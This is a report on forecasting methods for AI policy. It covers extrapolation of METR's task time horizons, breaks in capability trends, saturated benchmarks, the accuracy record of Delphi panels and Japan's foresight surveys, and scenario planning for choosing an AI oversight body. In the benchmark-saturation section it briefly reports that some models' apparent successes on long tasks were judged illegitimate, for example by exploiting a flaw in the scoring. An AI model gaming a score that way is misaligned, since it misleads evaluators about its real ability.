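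The comparison covers no more than 12 months. Under the definition of demonstrated validity, trend extrapolation of AI capabilities therefore has some support in the near range but none from this comparison in the middle range, where policy makers most often want to use it. Trend rules beat individual forecasters in a tournament that began in 2022, but that record is also short. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train on them.

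### Extending METR's task time horizon

METR's series is probably the most widely extrapolated measure of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays skilled people to complete over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent task time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which a model may finish much faster than a person would.

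In late 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50 percent task time horizon of about five hours. If this doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

5 hours × 2^(t/d)

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, based on models released since 2019. Models released since 2023 have improved faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's more recent estimate as 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days.

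| Doubling time | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 180 hours |
| 158 days | 25 hours | 610 hours |
| 129 days | 36 hours | 1,800 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 2,600 hours |
| 104 days | 57 hours | 7,400 hours |

After three years, a doubling time of seven months would let AI complete tasks that take a person about a month of full-time work, while a doubling time of four months would extend this to tasks that take over a year. Both rates are defensible readings of the same chart. The forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 14 after three, because on a log scale the error from a wrong slope grows in proportion to the distance extrapolated.

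Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Doubling times of seven and four months give almost exactly those two percentiles.

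On 5 March she wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people longer than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Extending METR's 129-day fit from Opus 4.6 to the end of December gives about 70 hours, which is also well above her 80th percentile.

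The starting value is uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could move all the task time horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, that would shift the date when models reach any given level by about five months. Officials can therefore trust the growth rate more than a forecast that models will reach 100 hours in a particular month.

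Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* used dollars throughout, which are a more regular unit than hours of human work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cotra raises a similar concern about very long tasks. A year-long software project is largely a collection of shorter jobs, so a team of AI agents that can do 80-hour tasks might manage much of it. The measured time horizon could then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability.

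### When the trend breaks

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the clearest break so far. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss leaves this stage out, so a capability forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed o3's improvement.

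Pretraining loss also began falling faster in February 2026. The change became public in November, when OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. An analyst who extended the old line from February would have expected a fall of under 0.02 by November, whereas the new line gives about 0.12.

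The forecast depends on why the rate changed. OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of better training methods as early as 2027, and if that has already begun, the steep line could continue or steepen. gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and the gains from that period may have arrived together once it fixed the problem. If so, the rate should slow again. Over the next two years, the steep line implies a further fall of about 0.31 and the old line about 0.04.

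According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, departs from its trend as OpenAI's loss does. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. These two scores don't establish a new slope, because a couple of results above the trend line are ordinary in a noisy series. They would justify starting the next forecast from 174 instead of from the old line.

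Breaks can also look different when the analyst splits a series by developer. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models caused the ECI's slope to double in 2024. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

That question matters for a forecast that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that most of the speed-up came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that outcome a chance of under 4 percent. In the update, they extended several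 simple trends to estimate when AI would outperform the best human research teams, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the speed-up is a one-time gain and those dates are too early. METR's estimate was also rough, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate.

The error formula handles such breaks poorly because it assumes a constant average step. One clear break in the ECI since early 2022 would suggest, very crudely, about an even chance of another within three years. Averaging the slopes would produce a middle forecast that neither explanation supports, so an analyst could instead give the official two forecasts, one for each slope, with a probability for each and a date by which new data should show which is closer.

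### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

Extrapolation also fails when the measurement stops working. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so better models cannot score much higher. A forecaster might then mistake the test's limit for a slowdown in progress.

METR's task set came close to this within a year. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January, METR introduced a larger set with a few longer tasks, but acknowledged that the newest models could already do most of the tasks in it (METR, 2026). The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

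Once the seven-month and four-month trends have both passed 16 hours, measurements on that task set can't be used to tell them apart. An official who relies on the series for 2028 is assuming that METR will build tasks that take people hundreds of hours, time people on them, and keep the results comparable with the old ones. Some apparent successes on long tasks are also invalid. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of those on tasks of over eight hours to be illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

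*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR published in November. New tasks extend the range of the series, but they can also introduce a bend that has nothing to do with AI progress. Analysts should check that several models have scores on both the old and the new tasks before joining the two sets of results.

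This is a practical problem for rules that depend on a score. If a law imposes extra duties on models with a task time horizon above 100 hours, its drafters should say what happens if no test can measure 100 hours. They could name a body to choose a replacement test. They could also use a second measure that doesn't saturate, such as training compute, although compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do.

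### Forecasting the score and forecasting its effects

Even a perfect forecast of a score would not answer most policy questions. METR warns that a task time horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can do a full day of a professional's work. Like new hires, its human testers start each task without the background an experienced employee has. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic checks, unlike most work, and its original study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace, though some chief executives have changed strategy because of it.

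Newer models are far better, but they still do worse on messy tasks than on well-defined ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Experiments can measure effects more directly. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large effect from one step in model quality, but it comes from one task that suits AI well. To predict effects from scores, an analyst would need such results for many tasks and several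 generations of models.

A labour ministry has more steps to forecast between a model's score and its effect on employment. A model that can do 100-hour coding tasks reduces employment only if firms buy it, reorganise their work around it and then hire fewer people instead of building more software. The errors in these forecasts add up.

Where the effect has its own data series, it is usually better to extrapolate that series. The number of software developers employed in 2028, for example, will already reflect how quickly firms adopt tools and what they do with the time saved. Employment reacts late, however, so a break in the capability trend in 2027 might not show up until after the ministry has set its training budget. Analysts could use capability scores to decide when to widen the uncertainty band on the employment forecast, but nobody has yet tested the link between those scores and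 employment one to three years ahead.

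## Delphi panels and the record of long-range technology forecasts

Many questions in AI governance have no data series to extend. Nobody publishes yearly figures on how much harm AI does in law courts, so an official who wants to know whether courts will need stricter rules in 2033 usually asks experts. A Delphi is the most formal way to do this, and it has an unusually long record because Japan has surveyed large numbers of experts about future technology roughly every five years since about 1970 and has checked their answers several times.

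### From a question to a median date

Theodore Gordon, who ran RAND's first large Delphi with Olaf Helmer, advises organisers in his manual *The Delphi Method* to start by choosing panellists for their knowledge rather than to represent a population. Organisers usually find these people through publications, recommendations from institutions, and experts who name other experts. Relying on experts to name each other can fill a panel with one clique, so Gordon suggests drawing up a table of candidates against the skills required. For a question about AI in courts, the skills might include machine learning, court procedure and public procurement, because AI researchers might know when the software will work but not when courts will buy it.

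Most panels have 15 to 35 members. Gordon expects 35 to 75 percent of invitees to accept, and 40 to 75 percent of participants to return a questionnaire. If half accept and 60 percent of those reply, organisers need to invite about 67 people to get 20 answers.

The next step is to word the questions. Experts asked "When will AI be common in courts?" must each decide what "common" means, so a better question is "In what year will courts in at least 14 EU countries use AI to draft judgments in small claims?", whose answer can be looked up. Gordon recommends that a small group test the questionnaire by filling it in. *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment* (Belton, MacDonald and colleagues, 2019) sets out six steps for running a panel, the first of which includes limiting the number of issues, since long questionnaires tire people.

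In round one, each expert gives a date, or a probability for each of several periods. In round two, the experts see the group's median and range, and those with answers at the extremes reconsider or explain them. Gordon's full version has two more rounds, in which the panel tries to refute those explanations before giving final answers. Large national surveys normally stop after two rounds.

The report then gives the median and usually the quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarter of answers. The range between the quartiles measures disagreement among the experts, though readers often mistake it for uncertainty. Suppose 20 experts all think that AI has an even chance of drafting small-claims judgments by 2033, and each thinks it could easily happen in 2029 or 2050. Both quartiles would be 2033, and the forecast would look extremely precise. To show the uncertainty,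 organisers have to ask each expert for more than one date or probability.

Several variants change the timing. In a real-time Delphi, which the Millennium Project developed, experts answer on a website, see the current average and everyone's reasons, and return whenever they like to revise their answers. Other organisers interview experts one at a time and tell each what earlier ones thought. Some have used voting terminals in a meeting room, where experts enter an estimate and how confident they are in it. A Delphi can also supply numbers for a computer model. The panel doesn't need to agree in that case, because the modellers can run the model with the highest and lowest estimates and see whether the difference matters.

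### RAND's pictures of 1984 and 2000

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. They set up panels on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people answered each one.

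The science panel began by naming breakthroughs that seemed "urgently needed and feasible" within 50 years. The researchers made a list of 49 items from the replies. In the second questionnaire, each expert spread probabilities for each item over several periods, and the researchers calculated the year by which that expert gave it a 50 percent chance of happening. In the third and fourth questionnaires, the researchers returned to some of the items that lacked a consensus and asked the experts for their reasons.

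The median forecast for chemical control over hereditary defects moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the interquartile range narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. The median for widely accepted personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The researchers changed the wording between rounds and the panel's membership also changed, so experts learning from one another can't explain all of the 67-year shift.

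Across the panels, the final gap between quartiles was typically five-eighths of the original gap. It also grew with distance. For an event with a median date *x* years ahead, the quartiles lay on average at about

2x/3 and 5x/3 years ahead

so a median of 2000 came with quartiles of about 1988 and 2024.

The science, automation and space panels also gave the year by which they were 90 percent sure each event would happen, which was about 1.8 times as far off as the 50 percent year. If an event had the same chance of happening every year, the 90 percent year would be 3.3 times as far off. The experts must therefore have believed that long delays were unlikely. At their usual ratio, a panel that gave fusion power an even chance by 1986 would have put the 90 percent year at about 2004.

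The table shows how some of the forecasts turned out.

| Forecast | Median | Quartiles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global communication by satellite | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Achieved in 1969 |
| Power from controlled nuclear fusion | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial plant yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
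| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |

Gordon and Helmer also combined the median forecasts into pictures of future years. Their picture of 1984 included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Their picture of 2000 included a crewed landing on Mars and a universal language that had emerged from automated communication. The medical forecasts were much more accurate, with organ transplants and artificial organs in common use by 1984.

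Gordon's own review in his manual, which he calls cursory, lists 13 forecasts as on target and five as big misses. The list is generous because it ignores dates. It counts automated translation as a success, although the 1964 report forecast that translating machines would be in use by 1984, decades before they could handle ordinary text well. The list also changes the panel's "reliable" weather forecasts to "more reliable" ones.

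Population is the easiest forecast to compare with a baseline. The panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. Growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the pace of the early 1960s, would have given about 4.7 and 6.4 billion. The actual populations were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion, so the trend was more accurate than the panel in both years. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the panel's estimates were well below an extrapolation of past growth. The panel expected people to accept birth control faster than they did.

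The space forecasts failed for a different reason. Forecasts for the near term had very narrow ranges of dates, which the researchers attributed to the firm timetable of the space programmes. Beyond that timetable, the dates depended on what governments would fund. The weapons panel gave dates for both normal funding and a crash programme, and for more than half the weapons it expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. Anyone who asks a panel about AI rules or capabilities could ask for similar pairs of dates, for example with and without an international limit on training compute.

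Gordon and Helmer published a list of the study's faults. Panel membership changed during the study, many questions were ambiguous, and experts answered outside their specialities. The researchers also admitted that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for reasons, so some unusual opinions disappeared without proper consideration.

### Do the rounds improve the answers?

Repeating a questionnaire is expensive, so it's worthwhile only if the final answers are better than the first. The natural baseline is a "statistical group", whose members answer once, without feedback, and a researcher averages their answers. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* and found that Delphi groups did better than statistical groups in 12 comparisons, worse in two, and equally well in two. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups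 in five comparisons, worse in one, and equally well in two. They did not consistently do better than other structured group methods.

This is good evidence that feedback can help, but not that it helps with long-range forecasts. Many laboratory tests used almanac questions, whose answers the researchers already knew. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave eight groups of about 20 students and graduates 40 questions about the near future, over two rounds. On the 32 questions that produced usable answers, Delphi worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions. The spread of answers was also more closely related to accuracy on the predictions than on the almanac questions. This supports using disagreement to judge how accurate a forecast is likely to be, at least in the short range.

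Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory Delphis differ from real ones in the panel's expertise and the kind of feedback, and they think a well-run Delphi might do better than the laboratory versions. It might also do worse on long-range forecasts. When a student who has misremembered the length of a river sees the group's median, the better-informed members' answers pull the student's estimate in the right direction. A panel of experts forecasting the state of AI in 2035 may have no better-informed members, in which case the second round would bring their forecasts closer together without making them more accurate.

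### Japan checks its own forecasts

Japan's surveys, which each cover about 30 years, are the best source of long-range results. The science ministry's research institute, NISTEP, has run them since the fifth, and has had expert panels judge old topics as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that at the end of 2009, 17 to 38 years after the first five surveys, around 70 percent of their topics had been fully or partially realised.

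The split between full and partial realisation matters a great deal. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) gives the results for each survey roughly 20 years after it took place. The topic counts come from Yokoo.

| Survey published | Topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
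| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell by almost two-thirds between the first survey and the fifth, but that doesn't necessarily mean experts got worse. Yokoo notes that later surveys included more fundamental science, which may take longer, and different panels judged them. The share rises as more time passes, but about 30 percent of topics stay unrealised however long the judges wait, some because they proved too difficult and others because they became irrelevant.

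"Partially realised" covers topics that came about only in part or that had come true from some points of view but not others. In 2009 the judges gave this label to space tourism and to a balance in the Earth's heat budget through human effort, though a critic could fairly call the second unrealised.

The 70 percent figure also does not measure the accuracy of dates. Yokoo explains that the assessors did not compare forecast dates with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something came about. A topic that experts expected in 1985 but that arrived in 2008 counted as realised. The surveys also sometimes listed competing technologies, which could not all have succeeded. Nobody set a baseline, so choosing easier topics could raise the figure. It shows that Japanese experts were good at listing things that would matter, but not that they could predict when those things would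 happen.

Topics in health, the environment and security had high rates of full or partial realisation, and information technology had a high rate of full realisation. Transport and energy had low rates. The reviews by Fye and by Albright also found a better record for computing forecasts. These results are somewhat encouraging for anyone who asks a panel what AI systems will be able to do.

The record is less encouraging for forecasts about rules and social acceptance. In 1992, Japan's experts expected that by 2006 there would be standards for releasing genetically modified organisms into the open environment, and that useful organisms would be in service there. They expected disposal of high-level nuclear waste by 2009. The judges marked both forecasts as unrealised and blamed social problems, not technical ones. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, but an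 AI governance panel will mostly face questions about rules and social acceptance.

Japan has since repeated the exercise more carefully. In 2022 the Institute for Future Engineering checked which topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys had come true (*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*, 2023). Its staff made a first judgement, searched public sources for evidence on topics that seemed to have come true, and sent experts a questionnaire about the topics they could not settle objectively.

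### Transport forecasts and their dates

Researchers at HSE University in Moscow applied a stricter test to three of the same surveys. *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues, 2026) examined 167 transport topics, which gave 647 observations. About 25 percent of the forecasts were realised, with a rate of 26.4 percent for first-round answers and 23.4 percent for second-round answers.

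The Moscow figure and Japan's 70 percent measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. If the success rate differs between rounds of answers to the same topics, the scoring must take account of the dates that experts gave, because whether a technology exists today doesn't depend on the survey round. Japan's assessors ignored those dates. Transport was also one of the weakest fields in the Japanese assessment. If partial successes are left out, the Japanese rates for all fields drop to between 10 and 28 percent, much closer to the Moscow figure.

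The three-point fall between rounds could be noise. If the observations split evenly, each round has about 320, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the rounds as separate samples even though they share topics. Still, there is no sign that the second round helped. In a related paper, Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025) treat convergence in the second round as a possible source of bias in large surveys.

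Experts' medium-term forecasts were often wrong. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests in a statement from HSE University that this is because experts can see that a problem will be solved but find it hard to say which of several similar solutions will win commercially. He gives the example of battery cars succeeding over hydrogen ones.

The experts behind Japan's own lists also foresaw the uses but got the equipment wrong. In 1992 they expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to reach almost every country by 2004, but another technology took its place. Yet each of the first five surveys had described services that people now use over the internet, such as making reservations and searching libraries remotely.

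Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, reached a similar diagnosis over a much shorter period. They revisited a study of the medical device industry after five years and found both developments that experts had expected but that did not happen (false positives) and developments that experts had missed (false negatives). They attribute the errors to biases in how experts think, particularly a failure to reason consistently about functions. An expert who reasons about functions first asks when patients will be able to measure their blood sugar without a needle, and only then considers which sensor might do it.

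### Late forecasts and early surprises

Much of the evidence supports adding a few years to a Delphi panel's forecast dates, an adjustment sponsors often ask about. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a follow-up with contributors to a 1969 Delphi. The forecasts had proved over-optimistic, and many contributors were disillusioned with the whole project.

In Japan, the forecast dates for some developments kept moving later. The table shows this for effective prevention of metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body. Where two dates appear, the topic was in both the medical and the life science sections.

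| Survey | Expected year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 / 2003 | 17 / 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 / 2005 | 15 / 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 / 2011 | 15 / 19 |

Respondents to the ninth survey, published in 2010, expected a drug to exist by 2023 and to be in general use by 2032. The goal had come no closer in 33 years. The expected date for city-wide traffic control also slipped, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

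One cause may be how panels collect their items. Asking for breakthroughs that are needed and feasible attracts hopeful answers before anyone gives a date. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel shows another possible cause. It rated ten measures against unemployment, including retraining and a shorter working week, for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood, and the three ratings were highly correlated. Good measures may be more likely to happen, but experts may also rate measures as more likely because they like them.

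A blanket correction would nonetheless be a mistake, because some fields advanced sooner than experts expected. In the 1992 survey, 46 life science topics had expected dates after 2010. By the end of 2009, the judges considered 29 of them fully or partially realised, compared with one or two topics each in energy and space. Across the surveys, 20 to 30 percent of the topics that experts had expected to be realised after the assessment were already at least partially realised by then.

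The clearest case is cloning, where experts in the sixth survey put the cloning of livestock from body cells at 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, soon after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the use of the median for the error, because it hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Fye and colleagues found that forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early.

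The direction of the error seems to depend on the obstacle. Projects that need expensive infrastructure or political agreement tend to take longer than forecast. When a single discovery could remove the obstacle, experts may overestimate the wait out of habit. AI policy questions often combine both kinds of obstacle. For example, when hospitals will let AI prescribe medicines depends on progress in AI, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated, and on medical law. A Delphi organiser can ask about the capability and the permission separately.

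### Judging a Delphi by something other than its dates

Many people who run Delphis would object to scoring them on forecast accuracy, because the surveys are meant to inform policy. NISTEP's *ST Foresight 2019* describes the purpose of Japan's government-funded surveys as providing basic information for science and technology policy, including the national plan. For that survey, 74 experts chose 702 topics, and about 5,300 people answered two rounds of questions looking as far ahead as 2050. Cuhls (2016) notes that Japanese long used one word, *yosoku*, for both forecasting and foresight, and only later began to separate them.

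A ranking of topics by importance can help funders decide what to support even when every forecast date is wrong. The survey may also affect when a technology arrives. A ministry that reads that a technology is 15 years away might pay to have it in ten, which would make the forecast inaccurate but still useful.

Another defence is that disagreement within a panel can be informative. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, argues that forecasts should be judged by whether they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Suppose half a panel expects AI to run court hearings by 2032 and the other half says never. If their reasons show that one half was thinking of parking fines and the other of murder trials, the organisers can remove the disagreement by rewording the question. If the two halves disagree about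 whether appeal courts would accept AI rulings, the official knows to watch those courts. Gordon argues that the method's value lies in the ideas it brings out, including the arguments for extreme positions.

This defence is strong for a small panel that exchanges reasons but much weaker for large national Delphi surveys. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, found that such surveys, with an average of about 2,000 participants and up to about 450 items, seldom asked people to justify their answers. When they did, organisers often summarised the reasons poorly between rounds. Organisers also made mistakes in summarising the numbers. Without reasons, a wide range of answers shows that experts disagree but doesn't explain why, and an official could use that explanation.

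Belton, Cuhls and Wright suspect that the design is political, since the sponsors may have different aims and may need to show that many experts took part. A minister can defend a list of priorities more easily when 5,000 people have endorsed it. That is a legitimate reason to hold a survey, but it doesn't justify quoting the median date as a forecast.

The defence also can't cover every use of the same report. The accuracy record for dates matters when an agency uses a Delphi's date to choose when a rule takes effect, but much less when it uses the ranking to divide a research budget.

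### Putting questions about AI to a panel

The AI items in these old surveys show how hard it can be to score a panel's answer, even decades later. Gordon and Helmer first asked their automation panel about machine intelligence too vaguely to produce agreement. They then asked when there would be a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

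The clearer definition made the question possible to score and brought the panel closer to agreement. It cut the range from 40 years to 16, but the narrower range missed. The original upper quartile of 2025 would have fitted events quite well.

Experts in Japan's 1992 survey predicted that AI technology that imitates the brain's thought process would exist in 2017. In 2009 the judges called it partially realised and listed it among the topics that had come early, though no system at the time did anything like what language models do now. Different judges could have chosen "not realised", and some neuroscientists might choose it today, since nobody has settled whether these models think as brains do. Experts in the 1977 survey expected people to program computers by voice by 1996. The 2009 judges marked this unrealised, citing a lack of need, but developers now dictate instructions to AI coding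 tools.

A panel on AI governance can avoid some of these problems. Gordon distinguishes between questions about what will happen, what ought to happen, and how to bring it about. Only answers to the first kind can be checked against later events. A panel's ranking of AI risks by severity, or its rating of safeguards by effectiveness, can't be given a Brier score. An organiser who wants a record of the panel's accuracy also has to ask some questions about what will happen by a given date.

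For the question of which new areas the AI Act should cover, the items could describe what AI does and to whom, such as deciding small claims without a judge, and omit the type of model. Experts could estimate the probability that each development will happen by the end of 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2033, instead of naming a single year. The organisers could then score the forecasts as each date passed and see how uncertain each expert was. A few questions that resolve within months, such as whether the Commission publishes its guidelines by August 2027, would show which panellists are well calibrated over short periods, although this wouldn't prove that they can forecast well seven years ahead.

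The organisers should also publish the first-round answers, the reasons given and the number of people who dropped out, and name the judges who will settle each item. Readers can then compare the two rounds to check whether the feedback improved the forecasts. If the second round is no better than a plain average of the first, the next panel could answer once and spend the time saved writing down its reasons.

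## Scenarios for questions without usable probabilities

Panellists' written reasons can be useful even where their dates and probabilities are not. Suppose a government has to decide in 2027 what kind of body should oversee AI. The body will open in 2029 and should still work in 2040. A forecast would help very little, because the question's terms are unstable and there are no past cases to count. The government can still work out how each design would fare in several different futures, and a panel's arguments are a good source of those futures.

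Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, base the case for scenarios on a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a card game, people can list every possible outcome, and only the probabilities are in doubt. In a large world the list is incomplete, so probabilities that add up to 100 percent leave nothing for events that nobody has thought of. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that long-term forecasting is impossible in systems that change in kind as they develop. That seems too strong in general, since forecasters beat a demanding baseline on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. It is more convincing for AI oversight in 2040, because nobody knows of anything there as stable as the engineering requirements for a bomb.

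### From a decision to a set of futures

The ministry should begin with the decision by asking, "Which design should parliament vote on in 2027?" This rules out most of what a group could discuss if asked the open-ended question, "What will AI be like in 2040?"

The next step is to list the forces that could change the answer, such as the pace of progress, the number of leading developers and public opinion. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) kept a factor on its first list of 25 only if that factor could change a major decision about policy, investment or research. It then cut the list to nine by dropping factors that mostly drive others or follow from them. For example, it treated a public backlash as a cause of other developments and job losses as a result. If a set of scenarios varies both a cause and its effect, some scenarios will contradict themselves and others will differ in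 wording but not in substance.

The ministry then separates what it can predict from what it can't. By 2040 the country will almost certainly still have regulators for medicines and banks, and the new body will have to compete with industry for engineers. These predictions belong in every scenario, and the scenarios differ in how the uncertain forces develop.

The simplest way to build the set is to combine the two most important uncertainties, which gives four futures. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) used this method to plan freight transport in the United States. The number of combinations grows quickly with more factors, so CFG looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes that could not sensibly occur together. With nine yes-or-no factors, ruling out one pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and ruling out one triplet removes 64.

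That saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one rule removes many futures at once. CFG ruled out futures without an international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. A Chinese developer with a one-year lead would meet both conditions, so the rule, read literally, excludes every future in which a Chinese developer has such a lead and no agreement exists. A ministry can catch such gaps by asking someone outside the team to describe a plausible future that the rules exclude.

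### Three options in four futures

Suppose the ministry's two uncertainties are whether AI keeps improving quickly and whether a few developers or many control the strongest systems. It is considering a licensing authority for the largest developers, AI units inside existing regulators, and a small testing institute that parliament could later expand. The table gives invented scores out of ten for how well each option would prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost. The ministry considers any score below five unacceptable.

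| Option | Fast progress, few developers | Fast progress, many developers | Slow progress, few developers | Slow progress, many developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Units in existing regulators | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Expandable testing institute | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The licensing authority does well when a few firms build the dangerous systems, but has little to do when progress is slow and there are many developers. Units in existing regulators understand hospitals and banks, but they can't inspect a leading AI developer. The institute can test models, lend staff to the regulators and take on licensing later. It is acceptable in all four futures and never more than three points behind the best option, though it is never the best.

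This doesn't settle the choice. If the four futures were equally likely, the units would average 6.5 and the institute 6.25. Let *p* be the probability of fast progress with few developers, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. The expected scores are then

units: 8 − 6p

institute: 6 + p

The institute has the higher expected score when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Nobody can estimate *p* precisely, but a minister may well have a view on whether it is above or below 29 percent. A minister who can't accept a score of two in any future would choose the institute without estimating *p*.

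The choice of futures can also decide the result. Without the first column, the units do better in every remaining future and there seems to be no reason to choose the institute, so leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. For example, an official who used CFG's set to test a ban on publishing model weights would find no future in which the ban did only harm, because CFG left out futures in which freely available models cause no large-scale misuse.

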